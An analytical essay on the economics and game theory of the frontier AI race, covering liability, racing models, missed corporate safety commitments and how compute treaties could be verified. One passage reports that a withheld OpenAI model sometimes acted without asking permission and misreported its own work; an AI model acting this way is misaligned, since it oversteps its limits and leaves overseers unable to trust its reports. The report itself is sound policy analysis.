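Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither own nor work for the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Even if a court could trace the harm, it could not collect more than the company owns, and shareholders would lose only what they had invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a breach that would raise its value by 2%, or $20 billion, but carries a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion. But the owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion, half of what they would gain. The breach is profitable for them even if the law makes the company liable for all the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared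 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment in advance, but the design would have to account for the limit on what a company can pay.

Managers may care even less about distant losses than shareholders do. A stock option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises and at worst becomes worthless. Anthropic has 1.77 billion options outstanding. Someone who decides to skip a test can sell their shares and leave years before a stolen or badly trained model causes harm. Investors may also push managers to hurry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that pressure for quarterly results leaves listed companies little room for safety work that takes months or years.

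Competition encourages some kinds of safety, because customers avoid products that leak their data or delete their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore predicts that companies will work hard to prevent many ordinary accidents. It finds that they neglect research on rare catastrophes, which have not yet reduced any company's sales.

Making companies pay for the harm would remove only part of the incentive to race, because each would still want the prize for arriving first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory wants the prize and counts only a third of the risk that its speed creates. In the model, they take 18 months if they race and would take 69 months under a common rule.

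Gan then compares how much damage each motive does. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the contest for first place accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing. If that chance is 25%, the contest accounts for only 44%, and the laboratories' neglect of harm to others becomes the larger cause. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of this result is more reliable than the percentages.

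### The NBER model of the AGI race

A company may still race even if it fully expects a catastrophe to destroy it along with everyone else, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn.

In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe, called "doom" in the model, but delays AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors teach, the model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and that unsafe AGI could lead to a catastrophe that affects every firm, whichever one caused it. Each firm also chooses only once, so it cannot watch a rival and adjust.

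When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Intuitively, a firm's safety work matters most if it reaches AGI first, which becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows.

When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 40 to the firm that gets it first, if it goes well, and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the winner can expect 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12. More firms then enter, everyone cuts safety, and the chance rises to 30%. The winner now expects 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2, since the expected value turns negative once the risk passes about 29%. Every firm would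 prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave each of them with 0. But a firm that loses to a rival expects −30, so it still tries to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. The authors therefore do not always recommend restricting compute. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The paper also finds that a cautious public project could improve welfare in some circumstances, as could ways for a firm to credibly commit to going slowly. However, having fewer developers would concentrate power, which worries people who study AI-assisted coups.

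Researchers disagree about how much one firm's commitment would achieve. In the NBER model, rivals slow down when a competitor convincingly promises to be careful. In Gan's model, they slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. In either case, rivals have to believe the promise, and they have little reason to believe it if they cannot see what the company runs internally.

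The NBER model helps explain why a company might sincerely lobby for a limit and later break it. As Bueno de Mesquita points out, a rule that binds everyone lets the company avoid a race it would rather not run. But once its rivals comply, secretly moving a little faster would still improve its chance of coming first. The model includes no inspectors or penalties, so it does not directly predict cheating.

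Two models differ on whether greater danger would stop the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the worse the potential catastrophe, the wider the range of conditions in which firms rush ahead at an expected loss. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The results seem to differ mainly because of what happens to the firm that comes second. It gets almost nothing in the first model and may be ruined anyway, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it keeps earning profits and can see whether its rival has paused. A regulator can influence both conditions by requiring companies to disclose internal AI models and by keeping the market open to more than one winner.

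### Missed, rewritten and disputed promises

Most of the evidence so far concerns voluntary promises, because few laws applied to frontier developers before 2025. Some companies missed deadlines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Musk's xAI published only a draft by then, gave itself three more months, missed that deadline too, and finished the framework in August.

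Other cases are disputed. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. The following year, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this research, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that much.

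Companies can also change a promise before it constrains them. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own, arguing that doing so would let less careful developers set the pace. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Neither change was a breach, but rivals and regulators can't rely much on a promise that the company may withdraw.

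The best-known alleged violation of a binding rule concerns California's SB 53. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, explaining that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute is over how to read OpenAI's own document, so a company under such a law has a reason to write vaguely. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

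The EU's voluntary code has been tested less, because the European Commission only gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act in August 2026.

### What restraint has cost

Companies have also held back when no law required it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its instructions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

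The decision probably cost OpenAI weeks rather than months of sales, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It also made some commercial sense, because few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. After the September incident, OpenAI went further and halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it investigated. That interrupted research as well as sales, so it may be better evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept a loss.

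Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run is harder to judge. Amodei calls it "substantial" because competitors are so close behind. Lifland's median estimate is that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Pretraining is one stage of development, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

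*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date or see when training begins. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives no sign that they saw it as expensive.

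Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier decision. Amodei has written that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says it does not always do so. A developer that withholds a model from customers can also still use it for research, so a limit that covers only releases would not remove that advantage.

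## Writing down the payoffs of racing and restraint

The motives for breaking a limit depend on what the rival does. A government that wants a decisive lead gains most by racing while the others comply. If it wants insurance instead, it races only because it expects the others to race. A payoff table separates these cases by listing four payoffs for each party: T for breaking the limit while the other complies, C for both complying, R for both racing, and S for complying while the other breaks it.

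We can fill in the table by asking which of the four outcomes each motive makes better or worse. A decisive lead raises T and lowers S. Hacking tools and power at home raise T and R by similar amounts, because they are useful whatever the rival does. Retaliation and lost allies lower T. Each party's four numbers must share a scale, but the units don't matter and the numbers don't need to be comparable between parties.

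Two differences between the payoffs then determine which game the parties are playing. Temptation is T minus C, what a party gains by cheating while its rival complies. Fear is R minus S, the loss it avoids by racing when its rival is racing.

| | R is higher than S | S is higher than R |
|---|---|---|
| T is higher than C | Prisoner's dilemma if C beats R; deadlock if R beats C | Chicken |
| C is higher than T | Coordination game | Harmony |

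In a deadlock, both parties prefer racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. In chicken, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. In harmony, each holds back regardless of what the other does. Nearly all of the debate about AI concerns the left-hand column.

### The RAND model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build the four payoffs from simpler quantities. Two equally matched countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. One country reaches AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, its gain from adopting AGI that someone else built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which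 is below one half.

If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. They suffer it even if the cautious country arrives first. This harm is easiest to read as an expected value, so c = 2 might stand for a 1% chance of a disaster that does 200 units of harm.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

| Outcome for one country | Formula | c = 1 | c = 2 |
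|---|---|---|---|
| T: accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| C: both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| R: both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |
| S: holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Subtracting C from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The racing gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is the extra chance of arriving first multiplied by the value of arriving first. Here it is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the racing gain exceeds c, a country does better by accelerating even when its rival holds back.

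R minus S equals the racing gain. The term c drops out because a country whose rival accelerates bears it whether or not it accelerates too. Accelerating is therefore the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is. The size of c affects only whether restraint is the best reply to restraint.

With c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating is the dominant strategy, so both countries accelerate and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. With c = 2, a country that accelerates alone gets 5.6, less than the 6 it would get if it also held back. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration, which makes this a coordination game.

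A country in the coordination game still has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. If the rival holds back, restraint is better by c minus the racing gain, or 0.4. If the rival accelerates, restraint is worse by 1.6. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds the racing gain divided by c, which is 80% in this example and would be 40% with c = 4. Two countries in a coordination game can still race for sensible reasons if each thinks the other's chance of holding back is below this threshold. Abraham and colleagues do not report the threshold, but it follows from their table and gives inspectors a target for how confident each country needs to be in the other's restraint.

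Nobody can measure A, B, c or x, so the next table shows how much the answer changes with the values assumed. It gives the shared cost above which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

| Value of arriving first (A − B) | x = 0.4 | x = 0.3 | x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The required cost varies sixteenfold across assumptions that a reasonable official might hold.

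The formula also leaves out gains that don't depend on arriving first. Suppose accelerating gives an intelligence service hacking tools worth 0.5, no matter who reaches AGI first. With c = 2, T rises from 5.6 to 6.1, which is more than the 6 from mutual restraint. The countries are then back in a prisoner's dilemma. A designer who counts only the race for AGI may therefore wrongly conclude that a limit needs no penalties.

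### Why a one-time prize weakens the threat of punishment

The two fishing villages face the same choice every year. If they care enough about future catches and don't know which year will be their last, each can keep to the quota because the other would otherwise overfish in later years. If they know which year is the last, both overfish in that year because neither can retaliate afterward. Since both will overfish in the last year anyway, the threat of doing so no longer deters overfishing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

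AGI is a prize that somebody wins only once. A country that cheats and arrives first in the same round has nothing to fear from later rounds, because there are none. Abraham and colleagues model this by letting the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives. In each round it fails to arrive with probability p, and each country then collects an interim return from ordinary AI progress. Call this return k when both hold back, m for a country that accelerates alone, and n for each when both accelerate. Both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. After some rearranging, their condition for restraint to last is

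(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(m − k) < c + p²(k − n)/(1 − p).

The left side is what a player gains by cheating. The player gets the racing gain only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and otherwise gets one round of different interim returns. The right side is what the player loses by cheating, which is the shared cost c plus the difference between restrained and racing returns in every later round.

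The example with c = 1 was a prisoner's dilemma when played once. If it is repeated with all interim returns equal, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cheating gains 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 and loses 1, so both countries hold back. At 80%, cheating gains 1.28 and restraint breaks down. The same agreement could therefore hold while AGI looks distant and fail as it gets close. Leaders who foresee that failure also have less to lose by cheating early. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival fixed, although they acknowledge that it may rise as research accumulates.

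The calculation also assumes that the rival notices after one round. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round and the rival needs ten rounds to notice, AGI arrives before the rival responds 65% of the time. Cheating then gains 1.04, and the threat narrowly fails to deter it.

Interim returns matter most when AGI is far away. As p approaches 1, restraint can last as long as each country earns more per round when both hold back than when both race. That might be true of countries that could put existing AI to use with the money they would otherwise spend on giant training runs. A company that loses customers within months of falling behind probably gains more from one round of cheating.

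### Would a greater danger stop the race?

In the RAND model, a large enough c makes an agreement possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan considers two countries that are already racing and asks when one will deploy AGI rather than let the other go first.

Suppose that AGI is worth 20 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, that deployment reduces the deployer's payoff by 10, and that it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −100 to each country instead. Going first yields 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. Going second yields −0.2 × 100 = −20, because the disaster would harm both countries. A country therefore goes first even though it expects a loss. If the disaster were ten times worse, going first would yield −194 and going second −200, so going first would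 still be better by 6.

With these numbers, going first beats going second whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, no matter how bad the disaster is. Going first is worth doing for its own sake only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse raises only the upper end of the range, to 262.5.

The algebra is sound and uses the same step that removed c from R minus S. But Tan's countries never choose between deploying first and neither side deploying, because the follower's −20 assumes that the rival is about to deploy. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model describes countries that can still choose whether to race, while his treats the rival's acceleration as the default. His result therefore covers only the half of the payoff table in which the rival races. A limit that both sides believed in would make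 the other half, in which the rival holds back, relevant again. Tan expects that if monitoring showed a rival to be years from deployment, the leader could go back to weighing benefits against risks. He also warns that the same monitoring could set off a sprint if a lagging country learned that its rival had almost finished.

The two models differ on the effect of "warning shots", Tan's term for serious but survivable AI accidents. Tan predicts that such accidents would slow the race only if they led governments to change the payoffs, for instance through liability. In the RAND example, an accident that convinced both countries that c is 2 rather than 1 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The countries would still need to trust each other, but an agreement would become possible.

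Other modellers question whether a careful party is as helpless against a racing rival as RAND and Tan assume. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can speed up or pause, the danger depends on how far the leading firm has run ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger for a while even if the other firm keeps going. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. Suppose the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant once capability outruns safety. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level cannot pace permanently. If it is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

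With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at 90% of full development speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up less growth.

### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

The popular argument for racing is that a country that pauses while its rival builds superintelligence loses for good. The online commentator Hunter Ash adds that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes both claims using a simpler model than RAND's. In the essay's model, if both countries pause, nothing changes and each gets a payoff of 0. A country that builds alone always wins the race, but it may lose control of what it built,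 which would ruin both countries.

If victory has value W and ruin does damage D, building alone beats mutual restraint only when the chance of ruin is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so with a ninefold ratio they would be in a coordination game or at the edge of one.

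The severity of defeat does not affect this threshold, because neither building alone nor mutual restraint involves losing to the rival. The essay correctly concludes that the fear of losing cannot turn a coordination game into a dilemma, so Ash is wrong about the type of game. But Ash is right that the game is hard to play, and the fear of losing makes it harder because a country must be more confident that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose that victory is worth 10, ruin is worth −90, and the chance of ruin is 20%. If defeat is worth −10, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If defeat is worth −50, that minimum rises to 71%.

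The ratio of D to W also depends on who is deciding. A reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The author replied that heads of AI labs might well think this way, but government officials mostly don't.

Executives' public statements give limited help in working out their payoffs. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer, since both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would keep to the pause if they were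 sure they could break it undetected.

Much of this quarrel is therefore about the sizes of A − B and c. Ash and his critic could fill in the same table and disagree only about how likely and how bad ruin would be. Aschenbrenner expects a lead to be decisive, so he would enter a much larger A − B than Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive. Better game theory won't settle disagreements about these values. The disagreements about logic concern what the parties can do. Tan leaves out the possibility that nobody goes first. RAND assumes that a careful country cannot reduce the danger once its rival accelerates, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that a leading firm can. Nobody can watch and respond in the one-shot RAND game or the NBER company model, but that is most of what firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A treaty designer can influence some of these conditions, so they are more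 useful to argue about than the exact value of c.

### Leaders and laggards

In the RAND model, the countries are equally matched, but the United States and China may not be. Roussel and colleagues give one country a lead and assume that if a country races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that chance but slows the country down. Pausing therefore makes the outcome safer even when the rival races, which it does not do in the RAND model.

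To apply their formulas, suppose the winner takes everything, there is moderate uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and losing control would be 1.5 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the countries are level, they face a coordination game. If instead the leader would win 80% of the time when both pause, the leader does best by pausing, whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 35%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The laggard would keep to a mutual pause only if it considered losing control at least 1.8 times as bad as victory is good. If the countries were level, 0.76 times would be enough.

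An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion informally. Two evenly matched runners should cancel the race if they can agree to, because each is about as likely to lose as to win. Parity is dangerous without an agreement, since a small burst of speed may decide the outcome, but it is also when both sides would gain most from an agreement. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) is more hopeful about some laggards. If the rivalry is only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

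### What each side knows and believes

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of modelling with "Racing to the Precipice", published in 2016. In their model, teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's progress. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model includes cases in which both sides hold back and cases in which both race. However, it assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race, and that teams can choose any level of safety rather than only pausing or racing. Roussel and colleagues changed both assumptions and found two further cases, the coordination game and the one in which the leader pauses while the laggard races.

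*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may compete harder when they discover they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In the RAND model, that means a lower x and so a larger racing gain.

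A treaty that makes each country's test scores public could therefore make things worse by showing that the race is close. Knowing whether a rival is keeping to the limit, by contrast, usually helps. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm develops AI until it stops for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, the race must end by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, which may destroy an agreement to stop early. Even faster detection restores the agreement. If trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

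A limit can fail because the two sides hold different beliefs, even when one of them sincerely wants it. In the RAND example, suppose that Washington thinks c is 2 and Beijing thinks it is 1 (the reverse would work equally well). Accelerating is then Beijing's dominant strategy. Washington would prefer mutual restraint, but if it understands Beijing's view it will accelerate too, because it gets 4 by racing and 2.4 by holding back alone, so the less worried party decides the outcome. The same thing happens if both believe that c is 2 but each thinks the other believes it is 1. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries share one assessment, so their model doesn't cover how to get them to share it. When beliefs differ, joint testing or an agreed account of an accident might help a treaty more than another inspector would.

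Tan describes another way beliefs can speed up a race. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, equal to the cost of disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. In the earlier example, a country that believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% gains another 100 × 0.1 = 10 by going first. That covers the cost of deployment, so the country would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The more it fears disaster, the stronger this reason becomes. If both sides think they are the safer one, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

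### Common errors in reading the table

A payoff table gives each country a single set of numbers, although no single person makes the country's decisions. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders within one government interpret the same uncertainty differently. They also bear different shares of the harm. Suppose that a country as a whole faces c = 2, but its intelligence service counts only half of that harm. The country gets 5.6 by accelerating alone and 6 by restraint, so it should comply. By the service's count, accelerating alone is worth 6.6, so it would rather cheat. Elections can have a similar effect, as Roussel and colleagues note, because a party that wants to keep the presidency may favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. It is safer to fill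 in a separate table for every body with the chips, money and authority to act alone.

A government that mistakes a coordination game for a prisoner's dilemma sees no reason to negotiate and may start the race it feared. If it does negotiate, it may demand penalties that the other side will never accept, when a reliable count of chips would have been enough.

The opposite mistake is as bad, and people who favour a treaty are probably more prone to it. With c = 1, even if inspectors prove that the rival is complying, a side still gains by cheating, because it gets 6.6 instead of 6. The agreement then needs a penalty for cheating that, multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 0.6. A designer who can't tell whether c is nearer to 1 or 2 should plan for the dilemma, since an unnecessary penalty does little harm as long as inspectors rarely accuse the innocent.

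## Estimating how large a hidden project could be and whether it would be found

A penalty deters cheating only in proportion to the chance of getting caught, so anyone who designs or judges a limit has to estimate that chance. They also have to estimate what a covert project could achieve before it is found. The two estimates depend on each other, because a project with more chips and staff works faster but is easier to notice. Discovery also has to come within the response window, which is the time between the start of a covert project and the point when responding no longer helps. There is no AI treaty to cheat on, so the published numbers are judgements, some based on detailed models and others admitted guesses.

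### Undeclared sites and misused chips

A developer can put chips in an undeclared building, or use declared chips for something other than what inspectors believe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems for verification, which means checking that another party is keeping a limit. A state can do either, but a company would probably misuse declared chips, since it already has the chips, staff and power supply.

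| Evidence | Undeclared site | Misuse of declared chips | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Show that chips are missing, but not where they are | Little help | Partly |
| Satellite images and power data | Show large sites | Little help | Yes |
| Inspections and monitoring devices | Help once somebody knows where to look | Could give the most detailed evidence | Visits yes, most devices no |
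| Intelligence agencies | Can help | Can help | Yes |
| Insiders | Can help | Can help | Yes |

Inspectors can look for hidden chips by comparing the number that factories shipped with the number they can count in declared data centres. Any missing chips are broken, lost or hidden. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, suggests that inspectors install cameras, count components at each stage of production and check that factories destroy defective parts. Older chips are harder to track because they have been sold and resold for years. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error in the records would leave 500,000 unaccounted for.

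Satellite photographs show data halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). At the two sites FAS examined, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, activity on the ground did not always match the companies' announcements. The method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 37,000 to 75,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same building can hold more H100-equivalents every year. Photographs also can't show the number or type of chips inside, or what they are computing. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that this makes satellite images of limited use for tracking compute. FAS acknowledges these limits but thinks images are good enough to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Electricity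 records narrow the search, though factories and smelters also use a lot of power.

Intelligence agencies and insiders can reveal either kind of breach. A state can spy without its rival's permission, but other governments may find its evidence hard to check. Whistleblowers are cheaper and need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each person on a covert project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in any year, the chance that at least one talks that year is 63% with 1,000 people and 18% with 200. A state can lower both figures by picking staff for loyalty.

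### What inspectors could check now, and what they could check in a few years

Checking what a declared data centre does is harder than counting its chips, because the owner won't let a rival read its models and data. The proposed solution is to compare the owner's account with physical measurements. The developer would declare which models it trained, and with which code and data. Computers that both sides trust would repeat a sample of that work and compare the results. Inspectors would estimate the total amount of computing from meter readings of the chips' power use. If the declared work accounts for much less than that total, the chips also did something else. Logs kept by the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between them, could provide a further check.

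Baker and colleagues sort these tools into six "layers". One is security features built into the chips, two are external devices (network taps and sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence). They conclude that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance soon. The technical ones could probably be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as detecting code and data designed to fool the checks.

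*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches a similar judgement from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve fast, and that armies and spy agencies use the chips for secret work that a treaty must still cover. It rates an agreement to regulate computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Verification would require purpose-built monitoring devices and a shared data centre that both sides had inspected. Satellites and spying alone would show a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its spending on compute and power, but would not reliably show what the chips were doing.

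Both reports appeared in 2025, and the five years start when governments begin funding the work. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend at first on chip counts, photographs, spies and people willing to talk. These are reasonable tools for finding a large undeclared site, but they are much weaker against a company that secretly trains a forbidden model on known chips, unless someone inside reports it.

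### Two proposed agreements

Two groups have worked out in some detail what an agreement between the United States and China might contain. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents with a commentary. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which makes its recommendation through a scenario in which Washington acts wisely and everyone else behaves as they normally would. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040.

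| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Keep developing AI, but slowly enough to make it safe |
| Training | Ban runs above 10^24 operations; approve and monitor runs from 10^22 | Train only in jointly audited data centres, below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Existing chips | Locate them and monitor their use | Locate them and move them to licensed data centres |
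| New chips | Track them from the factory | Send them only to licensed data centres |
| Research | Prohibit work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Slow the search for better algorithms and make the ideas public |

MIRI's proposed treaty would limit the training of a model to about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models. An executive council led by the two countries would run the agreement, and each could gather its own intelligence on the other. Enforcement would range from sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though they accept that the political will does not exist.

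Plan A lets AI improve until the mid-2030s, when it reaches roughly the level of the most gifted humans. Developers then stop and use those systems to work out how to control anything stronger. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives three reasons not to simply wait: treaties tend to fall apart, a hidden project would keep advancing, and chips and algorithms would improve until almost anyone could train a dangerous model. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the plan provides roughly a decade of slower and more open development.

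### How many chips could stay hidden

MIRI's estimate comes from a blog post defending the treaty against the objection that countries would cheat. Its author writes that nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring, but guesses "between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents". The upper end is fifty times the lower, and the post gives no calculation for either. The author expects the number to fall over time as hidden chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

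Plan A's supplement on covert projects gives a more detailed estimate. It considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, against an American government that carries out its side of the plan well. With 80% confidence, the effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that somebody finds the project later. These figures, too, are forecasters' judgements, however careful the modelling. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* uses a hidden share of 1.5%, which is slightly above the top of the supplement's 80% range and so close to its bad case.

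The two estimates differ more in the number of hidden chips than in how pessimistic their assumptions are. Plan A's deal comes later, when the world has far more chips, so even a small percentage is a large number. The same percentage of a smaller stock would be fewer chips, which is one argument for agreeing early.

Chip smuggling into China suggests that MIRI's range may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. They evaded American export controls, which is easier than evading a treaty that Beijing had also agreed to enforce. But Beijing might not enforce it, and the smuggled chips would then be an obvious first source of computing power for a hidden project.

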